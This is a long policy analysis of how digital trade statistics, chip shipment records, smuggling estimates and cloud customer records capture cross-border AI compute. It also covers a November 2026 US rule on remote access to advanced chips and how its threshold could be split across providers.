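From 1998, WTO members repeatedly agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) describes this moratorium as covering tariffs and other customs charges on products such as software and audiovisual content. It expired on 30 March 2026 (World Economic Forum, *MC14 in Yaoundé*, 2026), after a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, failed to renew it. According to the US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members had agreed to extend it to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked the deal.

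Many members are still trying to keep the ban among themselves. Global Trade Review's *Breakaway group of WTO members adopts first global digital trade rules* reports that 66 of them agreed to adopt a separate e-commerce agreement, which also prohibits these duties. The agreement's legal standing is in dispute, and at a WTO General Council meeting on 5–6 October, the United States criticised the director-general for accepting its deposit, while the European Union defended her right to do so (Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026)). The meeting produced no decision on the moratorium, which Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* described as "currently lapsed".

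Under the moratorium, governments promised not to charge duties on digital deliveries, but they could still keep records of them. A government could have required importers to declare digital purchases at a zero rate while it was in force. Its expiry allows governments to charge duties, but it neither requires anyone to declare digital purchases nor gives customs officers a way to see inside an encrypted connection.

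A government that introduced a duty would need a declaration, most likely from the seller, the buyer or a payment company. A 10% duty on the Brazilian company's $1 million subscription would produce a $100,000 bill and a record of a $1 million purchase of digital services. The record would not need to name the model or give the number of requests. A free download would incur no duty because it has no price. A charge per gigabyte would apply to free files, but even the busiest chatbot account sends far less data than a household that streams films.

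### What the new manuals would reveal

In March 2026 the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new manual on services trade and endorsed a more detailed classification to go with it. BPM7 also separates computer and information services from telecommunications at the top level. This helps anyone studying AI, because cloud computing no longer shares a heading with phone calls and internet access, though its new heading still covers far more than AI.

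The main manual on digital trade is the WTO's *Handbook on Measuring Digital Trade* (2023), written jointly with the IMF, the OECD and the UN trade agency UNCTAD. It defines digital trade as international transactions that are ordered or delivered through a computer network, or both. Countries should already be recording all of this trade, so the handbook helps them classify it but doesn't add free transactions. API access would count as digitally delivered, as would a legal opinion sent by email.

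The proposal that comes closest to measuring capability is in the draft digitalisation chapter, which encourages countries to report AI systems separately within their investment in software. This could show which countries are building models, which no trade category does. But statisticians usually value software that a company develops for itself by what it cost to make. If a laboratory in one country spends $100 million on a model and a laboratory in another builds an equally good one for $10 million, the statistics will show ten times as much AI in the first country. A multinational can also move the asset to another country by assigning ownership to a foreign affiliate that funds the work. The university in Vietnam would still have no recorded AI asset, because it paid nothing for its copy.

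BPM7 and the matching national accounts manual also treat data as an asset, usually valued at cost if a company collects the data itself. Sales of data across borders count as trade in services. These rules will miss much of what matters in distillation. If a laboratory spends $200,000 on API requests and trains its own model on the answers, the trade figures record a $200,000 purchase of computer services. They would record the same purchase for a company that spent $200,000 on API requests for customer support, although only the laboratory would have a new model afterwards.

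The cloud guidance could lead to better figures for rented compute. Its sample questionnaire asks companies which types of cloud service they use, where the data centres are, how much they spend abroad and whether the billing address differs from the data centre's location. Good answers would fix some of the attribution errors, but they would still measure spending, which is a poor guide to computing power. For example, $1 million would rent 57 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each, but only 19 at $6. Actual prices depend on the time of use, the server's location and the amount of memory, among other things.

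Asking companies how many hours of AI chips they rented, and of what type, would also help. Cloud providers charge for computing by the hour or second, so large customers should have this information on their invoices. The answers could be converted directly into H100-equivalents, like chip counts on customs forms. But companies would have to answer, and BEA's experience with a much simpler question suggests they may not.

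## Chip shipment records and estimates of diversion

In November 2026, a Shanghai bank's filings with Chinese regulators listed a rack of Nvidia hardware as security for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan. The serial number in the filings identified the rack as a GB300 NVL72, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Shipping that product to China requires an American licence. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, then said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia as a licensed sample in late 2025, but how it reached Shanghai is unconfirmed (Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026)).

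Diversion is the movement of controlled goods to a buyer or country other than the authorised one. Records of individual sales and shipments can sometimes reveal a single diverted rack, which monthly trade totals cannot, but in this case they show only the start and end of the route. Most evidence of diversion has similar gaps.

### Records from sellers, carriers, buyers and courts

Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs through distributors, server makers and cloud companies, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains. Its sales records therefore often end with a company that plans to resell the hardware. Each later seller knows its own buyer, but no company has records of every sale.

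A bill of lading, the receipt that a carrier issues for cargo, names the sender, the recipient and the goods. Data companies collect these documents and individual customs entries from countries that release them. Analysts can use these records to find a single shipment of servers, along with its value and sometimes the model number. But people can falsify the forms, and an import entry doesn't record what the recipient later did with the goods.

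Chinese universities, ministries and military units publish notices of what they want to buy, sometimes naming an Nvidia product. Costello (2026), working for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced 374 companies involved. Tom's Hardware reports that The New York Times found about 500 instances in such records of military units trying to get Nvidia hardware. The records run from 2019 to 2025, and the American controls on these chips began in October 2022, so some of those purchases may have been legal at the time. A tender shows only that a buyer requested the chips. A signed contract is better evidence that the buyer obtained them, although the supplier may still fail to deliver.

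Company registries list owners, directors and sometimes accounts. They can show that a large buyer is new, has little money or belongs to someone in China. Those are good reasons to investigate, but registries don't record where a company keeps its servers.

Some Chinese records show that hardware is in China but not how it got there. Tax invoices show that Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, sold about 300 servers with restricted chips to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*). It is unclear where Sharetronic got them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal in China. This may be why companies there record such deals in invoices and loan documents.

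Prosecutors can obtain private messages and bank records, so an indictment often describes more of the route than any other document, but it is still an accusation and may combine completed shipments with failed ones. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors said that 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, reached China, while law enforcement stopped two further attempts involving H100s and H200s. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a ring that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of chips (The Wire China). Because that total includes attempted exports, it can't be used as an estimate of what arrived.

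Not every charge concerns where the servers went. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading the American server makers Dell and Supermicro about who would use their servers. A conviction would establish that the men lied to the suppliers, but not necessarily where the servers ended up.

Court records also arrive late. Most export investigations take years, a defence lawyer told Gerut, and cases now under investigation may not lead to charges for several more. Court records will therefore always understate diversion in the most recent year.

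### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. From 2023 to November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg. Crypto News Navigator's account of the Bloomberg report attributes the count to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records.

In late 2025, Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites at the US government's request and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China, but Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling any (Grunewald, 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not give a number.

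There are reasons to doubt both sides' figures. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia told US officials it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware. But some of the 50,000 chips may have been too new to find. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, and Nvidia was already describing the results of its checks in the middle of that month. If the 136,000 includes those chips, more than a third of the gap could be hardware still in transit or in boxes.

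Reports of the gap may not all describe the same one. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and that this count was 50,000 too low. Such an error would mean that Nvidia had lost track of its partners' sales, whereas a shortfall in a physical inspection could mean that someone had moved the chips.

Megaspeed's company filings look suspicious but prove little. Thairath Online reports that the company had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, and its imports through 2025 were worth about 800 times that. But Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as security, and a company with such a backer needs little cash of its own. The loan raises the question of who controlled the chips, which matters for the rules on renting them abroad, but it isn't evidence that the chips were moved elsewhere.

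The Shanghai data centre with the GB300 rack also has ties to Megaspeed, although two other companies installed the Nvidia hardware there. The published evidence does not prove that Megaspeed sent chips to China, but it also does not account for every chip the company imported.

### Supermicro

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, with directing a scheme to send the company's servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Supermicro does not face charges.

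The headline figure of $2.5 billion is the value of the servers the front company allegedly bought, not the amount smuggled. Prosecutors say most of these servers went to China, but the only shipments they specify are $510 million worth in April and May 2025, about a fifth of the total. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. At the same rate, the $510 million would be about 29,000 H100e.

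Limits on power and storage space support the broader allegation. Grunewald reports that the buyer was OBON, a Bangkok firm, and that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. Servers can be stored without power, but according to the indictment, the front company didn't have room for them. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

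### From allegations to a total

Epoch AI estimated how much computing power smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. It made one estimate from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from evidence of chips on sale in China, then combined them. Neither estimate covers Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries.

The first estimate starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The list totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, which Epoch AI describes as nearly 300,000. Cases involving Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 H100e, or 89% of the total. The only entry that Epoch AI's notes tie to a plea deal is 1,776 H100s that the company Hao Global sent to China, or 0.6% of the total.

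The list could overstate smuggling, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, or understate it, because it leaves out cases that nobody has reported or prosecuted. Epoch AI corrects for both with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random values for each uncertain quantity. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers went to China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then reduces the total by a further 20% or so for inaccurate reporting, and divides by its estimate of the share of smuggling that has come to light, which has a median of 25%.

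A simplified version that takes the middle of each range gives a similar answer:

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| All chips on the list | 282,000 |
| Count 75% of Supermicro's, 50% of Megaspeed's and all others | About 190,000 |
| Multiply by 80% for accuracy | About 150,000 |
| Divide by 25% for detection | About 600,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation has a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

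The estimate depends most on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light. If the rate is only 10%, the 150,000 in the table implies a total of 1.5 million. If it is 80%, the total is about 190,000. These totals nearly match the ends of Epoch AI's interval, so a reader who disagrees with the detection rate can roughly approximate the model's result by dividing 150,000 by a different rate.

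Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for that rate in the main text, but a range of 10% to 60% in a footnote. At 60%, the simplified total would be 250,000 H100e, about a third higher than at 80%. The difference affects only the low end of the estimated total, which a government would need in order to say that smuggling is at least a certain size.

No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI drew on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and argues that catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. That is a reasonable argument for a higher rate than for drugs, where a seizure may reveal only one load. But it doesn't establish whether the rate is 25% or 50%, and using 50% instead of 25% would halve the estimated total of smuggled chips.

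Dividing by a detection rate also magnifies any mistake in the list. With 80% accuracy and 25% detection, each H100e that Epoch AI counts as having reached China adds 3.2 H100e to the total. If Nvidia showed that all of Megaspeed's chips were outside China, the simplified estimate would fall by about 180,000 H100e.

New allegations should not automatically raise the estimated total by the same factor. In the autumn of 2026, The Information reported that, according to two people, a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than all the chips on Epoch AI's April list, although Grunewald notes that it's unclear how far the claim overlaps with Megaspeed's own purchases. If the claim is true, the list was far too short, but the share of smuggling that has come to light would also be higher. Dividing the longer list by the old 25% would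 therefore count some hidden chips twice.

### Estimating from the market in China

The second method uses sellers' listings. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, they offered an average of about 1,200 GPUs per listing for servers and 400 for separate cards. This implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. Two brokers can advertise the same servers, and a seller can advertise chips that don't exist.

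Its main estimate comes from simulating small purchases through shell companies and larger ones through cloud companies acting as fronts. The median was about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year, though the share ranged from 1% to 40%.

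Epoch AI's resale model follows CNAS in multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, and for most of the period it assumes that each sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Because these ranges are so wide, the natural midpoint is the one that is the same multiple of the low end as the high end is of it. That gives about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each:

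75 × 1,600 = 120,000 chips

Epoch AI also accounts for buyers who import chips without using this market. It assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through visible sellers, which would raise the estimate from 120,000 to about 146,000 chips.

For 2025, Epoch AI widens the range to between 20 and 200 sellers, because reporters published less about their number. It also allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when the US government had restricted the H20, the slower chip that Nvidia designed for China. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips entered China in that period, and that one seller handled almost $400 million. Over the two years, the resale model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

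The evidence here is mostly what sellers told reporters. Brokers may exaggerate to attract customers or keep quiet to avoid attention. The highest assumed value for sales per seller is almost 60 times the lowest, so the model is mainly useful as a rough check on the diversion estimate. Its results suggest that the estimate is not wildly wrong.

### How the two estimates become one

The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Although Epoch AI gave more weight to the diversion estimate of 530,000, the combined estimate is closer to the resale estimate of 700,000 because Epoch AI averaged individual simulation results rather than the two medians.

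If each model gives three equally likely estimates of 200,000, 500,000 and 1.4 million, both medians are 500,000. Pairing every estimate from one model with every estimate from the other and averaging each pair gives nine results. Their median is 800,000, because the 1.4 million estimate raises the average of every pair that includes it. Averaging also makes extreme totals rarer, because both models have to give extreme estimates at once.

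Averaging the two models' estimates makes the published interval narrower than the evidence justifies. Narrowing is legitimate when the estimates have separate errors that tend to cancel, but several of the same smuggling cases appear in both sets of evidence. If Epoch AI had instead pooled the two models' simulation results, the lower bound of its 90% interval would have been between 180,000 and 230,000 H100e, and the upper bound between 1.6 million and 2.3 million.

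Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000 H100 equivalents. That is too strong, because its own combined interval leaves a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000, and its diversion model alone is consistent with a considerably lower total.

Even so, the median is three times the computing power of all the H20s that China imported before the April 2025 restriction, which Epoch AI estimates at about 220,000 H100e. It would be roughly a third of China's total compute by Epoch AI's estimate, or about a quarter of the 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e estimated in *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy.

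Nvidia has called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The median estimate of smuggled compute is only about 3% of the world's AI compute, so smuggling could be a minor part of Nvidia's business and still be one of China's main sources of advanced chips.

### Comparing the estimates

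Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compared its own medians with both:

| Period | CNAS or ChinaTalk, chips | Epoch AI, chips | CNAS or ChinaTalk, H100e | Epoch AI, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (CNAS) | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years (ChinaTalk) | 378,000 | 466,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |

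Epoch AI estimated the chip count for both years by adding the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures. The yearly medians don't sum exactly to the two-year medians because the estimates are skewed, and medians of skewed estimates generally don't add up.

Epoch AI's two-year total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in H100e but only 23% higher in number of chips. The rest of the difference comes from their assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes more H100s and fewer A100s in 2024, and it assumes that about half the chips in 2025 were B200s or B300s, which are newer and more than twice as fast as the H100. It has some evidence for the 2025 assumption, since the Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after chip on the Chinese market and the Supermicro indictment describes shipments of B200s.

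All of the 90% intervals overlap widely. ChinaTalk's runs from 194,000 to 1.3 million H100e, which includes Epoch AI's median. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took part of its resale model from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers or the size of their orders, the later estimates probably share some of the error.

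### Fifty shipments and 56 chips

Searches for documented cases find far less diversion. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, examined Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

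The university chips cost about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain about 450 chips, and the two findings together would cover about 500. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 is 466,000 chips, more than 900 times as many.

Most of this difference comes from what C4ADS could count. It included only chips that the documents explicitly mention, and its procurement search covered about six months. According to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), institutions often buy the chips in large orders with many other products, so a search can easily miss them. Private AI developers are probably much bigger buyers than universities, and they have no general duty to publish their contracts. In an earlier search, in 2024, C4ADS reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents and identified only 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips (C4ADS).

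The procurement documents vary in how strongly they show a purchase. A contract for four A100s awarded by a state research institute under China's industry ministry is fairly clear evidence. A maritime university's tender for ten gaming cards and two A800s, a version of the A100 made for China, is weaker evidence because the university had not yet awarded the contract.

Large schemes may also be missing from the trade data. The Supermicro case alone involves almost 190 times the value of the 50 shipments, and it became public through a criminal investigation. This kind of search can't find shipments that smugglers describe falsely or send through a country that doesn't release its shipping records.

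C4ADS is right that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, but they can't show by how much. If smugglers had moved only 5,000 chips in those years, C4ADS might still have found the same 500. Its results therefore prove that diversion happens and show some of the places it passes through, but they don't support an estimate of 466,000 chips over one of 50,000.

### SemiAnalysis and the 1.5 gigawatts

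The semiconductor research company SemiAnalysis has published a much larger figure. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, wrote in November that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. This figure measures the power the chips would draw, not the number of chips.

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts 1.5 gigawatts into as many as 1.5 million chips, allowing one kilowatt for each. If the 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case needed about 100 megawatts, 1.5 gigawatts would supply about 1.2 million chips, or 2.1 million H100e for the same mix of models. That is more than three times Epoch AI's median, although it covers most of an extra year.

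SemiAnalysis says it consistently sees more GPUs leaving the supply chain than it can find in data centres outside China. This comparison is very sensitive to error. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e is only about 3% of world compute, so overlooking 3% of the world's chips in ordinary data centres and warehouses would create an equally large gap. SemiAnalysis sells its full model to subscribers, so non-subscribers can't check how it handles this problem.

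*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) notes that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. This is mainly because Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan.

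Ordinary office servers shipped along the same route would also raise the ratio of 75, so unit prices are better evidence of AI server shipments. Nanos and colleagues divided the value of the trade through Malaysia and Indonesia by the number of units and got $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. They put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

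Some of that may have been legal. The United States began allowing sales of H200s to China in December 2025, and Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 have arrived. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, they would be worth $2 billion. Even if all of them came through Malaysia and Indonesia, they would account for less than a fifth of the $11 billion.

If the rest is mostly restricted hardware, Chinese importers have been declaring it to their own customs service. That is plausible, because the American controls bind the exporter, and a Chinese importer may have little reason to hide the goods. The individual declarations behind the totals could help identify the servers, but the Chinese government has no obvious reason to share those records with the United States.

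## Data centre inventories, cloud customer records and the rules on remote access

A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia and use them over a network without smuggling them. The servers stay where the exporter sent them, and the customs forms are accurate. Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips accessed remotely in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank.

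Researchers publish inventories of data centres, but these rarely identify who rents the chips. That information is often in cloud providers' customer records, which outsiders seldom see.

### Inventories of cloud regions and clusters

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, counts cloud regions, which are groups of nearby data centres that a provider sells as one location, such as Frankfurt or São Paulo. The large providers publish lists of their regions and the hardware customers can rent in each. Researchers use these lists to count the regions in each country that offer AI accelerators. Because the lists name the chip models, researchers can also separate regions with chips suited to training large models from those with only older or smaller ones.

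The method is cheap and anyone can repeat it. Providers also have little reason to advertise chips they don't have, because customers would notice. But a region counts once whether it has 500 chips or 50,000. If one country has a single region with 50,000 H100s and another has three regions with 1,000 each, the second country scores three times as high with about a seventeenth of the computing power. The count also leaves out clusters that companies and governments build for their own use, and smaller cloud companies outside the survey.

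Epoch AI's data on clusters are more detailed. A cluster is a group of chips wired together so they can work on one job. Each entry gives the cluster's location, owner and starting date, where known, along with the number and type of its chips, if known, which allows conversion to H100-equivalents. The researchers rely mostly on company announcements, news reports and other public documents. Epoch AI estimates that the data cover only 10 to 20% of the computing power in the world's AI clusters.

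A sample of that size could still give the right national shares if it covered the same fraction of every country's computing power. In an analysis published in 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the data and China about 15%. If the data covered 10% of China's computing power and 20% of every other country's, the true shares would be about 65% and 26%, and the United States would have 2.5 times as much as China rather than five times. Chinese owners have had good reason not to disclose clusters of restricted chips, so the data quite likely understate China's share.

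Both inventories go by where the chips are, regardless of who uses them. If a Chinese developer rented 8,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a data centre in Malaysia, Epoch AI's data would put all 10,000 in Malaysia, and the OECD's method would add at most one region to Malaysia's count. Neither figure would change if a Malaysian university took over the developer's chips. Cluster data sometimes list a main user as well as an owner, but only when someone has announced the arrangement or a reporter has uncovered it.

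Data centre inventories are a poor guide to what Chinese developers can do, if the Carnegie Endowment is right about where they train their models.

### What a cloud provider knows about its customers

For billing, a cloud provider keeps each customer's account name, usually a company registration and a contact address, and details of the card or bank account used to pay invoices. It logs the network addresses from which people sign in. It also records which chips the customer reserved, in which data centre and for how many hours, and how much data went in and out. Whoever runs the data centre measures its power use.

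These records convert into computing power far better than an invoice total does, and the provider has them almost at once.

The content of a job is much harder to see. A customer who uses a provider's ready-made training tools may reveal the size of the model and the type of data. A customer who rents whole machines installs their own software, and the provider normally sees only that the machines are busy. The customer can encrypt stored files, and recent Nvidia chips can protect data from the machine's operator even while processing it. Contracts also usually forbid the provider from inspecting the content.

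Network addresses are weak evidence of nationality. An engineer in Beijing who connects through the company's Singapore office appears to be in Singapore. A company's registration is better evidence, but it may lead only to a subsidiary or a reseller. In this invented chain, a Chinese developer rents chips through its subsidiary:

| Party | Its customer | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the building | Owner of the servers | Power, cooling, number of racks |
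| Owner of the servers | A reseller | Chips reserved, hours, network traffic |
| Reseller | A company in Singapore | Account details, payments, sign-in addresses |
| Company in Singapore | Its parent in China | The job itself |

The server owner has the best record of how much computing power the customer used, but only the reseller knows which company that customer is. Even the reseller may not know that the customer has a Chinese parent company unless it asks. Attributing the chips correctly would require combining records from at least two companies, which may be in different countries.

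Banks run know-your-customer checks, verifying a client's identity and owners before opening an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed similar checks for American cloud companies, which would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and network addresses. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China has a narrower requirement, that Chinese buyers use "rigorous" checks to keep unauthorised parties from using their chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

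A provider can verify documents, but it can't easily spot a front company that also has a real business.

### Telling training from inference

A provider that can't read a job may still be able to guess its type. The best clue is usually the traffic between servers. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights by running many copies at once on different data. After each step, the copies must combine their adjustments to the weights. At two bytes a weight, each copy's adjustments come to 140 gigabytes, and with a common method of sharing them, each copy sends about twice that. If a step takes ten seconds, each copy sends about 28 gigabytes a second to the others for weeks. A chatbot that gives 1,000 answers a second, at three kilobytes each, sends its users three megabytes a second, about 9,000 times less.

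Other signals point the same way:

| Signal | Typical large training run | Typical chatbot service | What blurs the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between servers | Heavy and regular | Much lighter | Training methods that share updates less often |
| Traffic with the internet | Little after the data arrive | Many small requests | Fake requests added by the customer |
| Power use | High day and night | Follows the users' day | Batch jobs that fill quiet hours |
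| Storage | Large copies of the model saved at intervals | Few large new files | Other software that saves large files |

These signals should easily separate a months-long training run on 10,000 chips from a public chatbot. Many jobs fall between the two. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of how developers train models, the model produces many answers and a program scores them before each update to the model. Most of the chips may therefore be running inference at any given moment, even though the purpose is training. A company that uses one model to write training material for another also runs inference, but with a steady load and no outside users.

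A dishonest customer can make its computing work look like an ordinary service, though the work then runs more slowly and is more expensive. A provider's guess about the work is therefore reason enough to question the customer, but it would be weak evidence in a prosecution.

### What the November 2026 rule controls

BIS long treated cloud computing as outside the export rules. It took that position in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to a note from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But since November 2023, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China have needed a licence to receive advanced chips, even at an office in another country, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese company's Singapore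 subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy 1,000 H100s but could rent them without one.

BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers need a licence to export, re-export or transfer chips abroad when they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the more than 20 countries under an American arms embargo.

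AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short news item, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. This is fair as to the rule's effect but not how it works, because the licence requirement applies to the chips. The server maker that ships the chips applies for the licence, or the data centre's owner does if the use changes later, rather than the Chinese customer. BIS decides applications case by case, so the rule isn't a ban.

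Knowledge under American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids finding out, so a server maker can't protect itself by never asking who the customers are.

Suppose a server maker ships 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Japan, where a Japanese carmaker plans to rent them all. The shipment needs no licence under this part of the rule. Six months later the carmaker leaves, and a Chinese company's subsidiary rents 1,000 of the chips. The data centre's owner now needs a licence, although the chips haven't moved. The law firm Morrison Foerster says that the requirement applies even if the owner had no part in the original sale, and that the usual exemption for foreign goods with only a small share of American content doesn't apply.

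The control covers advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory shipped by itself, which the United States regulates separately.

### The threshold in chips

The licence requirement applies above an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. That is 95 servers with eight chips each. Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers:

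| Hardware | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | About 2,400 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| GPU in a GB200 rack | About 39,500 | About 304 |

A GB200 rack has 72 GPUs, so a customer could rent four racks without reaching the threshold but not five.

A customer at the threshold, renting 760 H100s at $2 an hour each, would pay about $13 million a year. At the power use per chip in the Supermicro case, those chips would draw about one megawatt, or 2% of the supply to a 50-megawatt data centre. An inspector could not notice such a customer from the electricity bill, but the provider's reservation records would show it immediately.

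A customer just below the threshold can still train a useful model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the full training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A customer with 750 H100s could run that many GPU hours in about five months. The figure excludes earlier experiments, which can take more computing time than the final run. The threshold does make training at the largest scale much harder, but any fixed threshold will become less meaningful as training methods become more efficient.

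### Linked data centres and divided orders

A provider could try to stay below the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings, so the rule also applies the threshold to "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as networked facilities that can share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Two sites with 500 H100s each would count as one site with 1,000 if the provider ran them this way.

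A customer could instead rent from unrelated companies. Ten unconnected data centres could each supply 700 H100s, or about 11 million TPP, for a total of 7,000 chips, and each operator might not know about the other rentals. This would be awkward for one large training run, because the sites would have to exchange data quickly and might then count as linked. It would suit inference very well, since each site could answer a share of the users' requests by itself.

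Whether the rule counts each customer's computing power separately or adds it together could matter even more. Suppose a data centre rents 300 H100s to each of four unrelated Chinese companies. Each company has about 4.7 million TPP, and the four together have about 19 million. BIS's explanation refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies", so it can be read either way. Morrison Foerster seems to prefer the combined total, since it suggests that operators consider separating the computing power for all such customers from the rest. It also names the threshold and the counting method as important subjects for public comment.

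If the total is counted separately for each company, the data centre in this example needs no licence and may report nothing. If it is counted across all such companies, the provider has to check even its small customers, because any of them could take the total over the limit.

### Ownership checks and the exception for recommender systems

BIS expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must check customers for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or a D:5 country. This search is wider than the licence test. For example, a Singapore company with a 20% Chinese shareholder would need a closer look, but wouldn't usually have a Chinese ultimate parent.

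Garekar (2026) explains in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that data centres in Singapore will, in practice, have to find out whether their clients are shell companies or subsidiaries of Chinese groups. Where company registries don't list owners, the data centre relies on what the client declares, and each seller further up the supply chain relies on the data centre.

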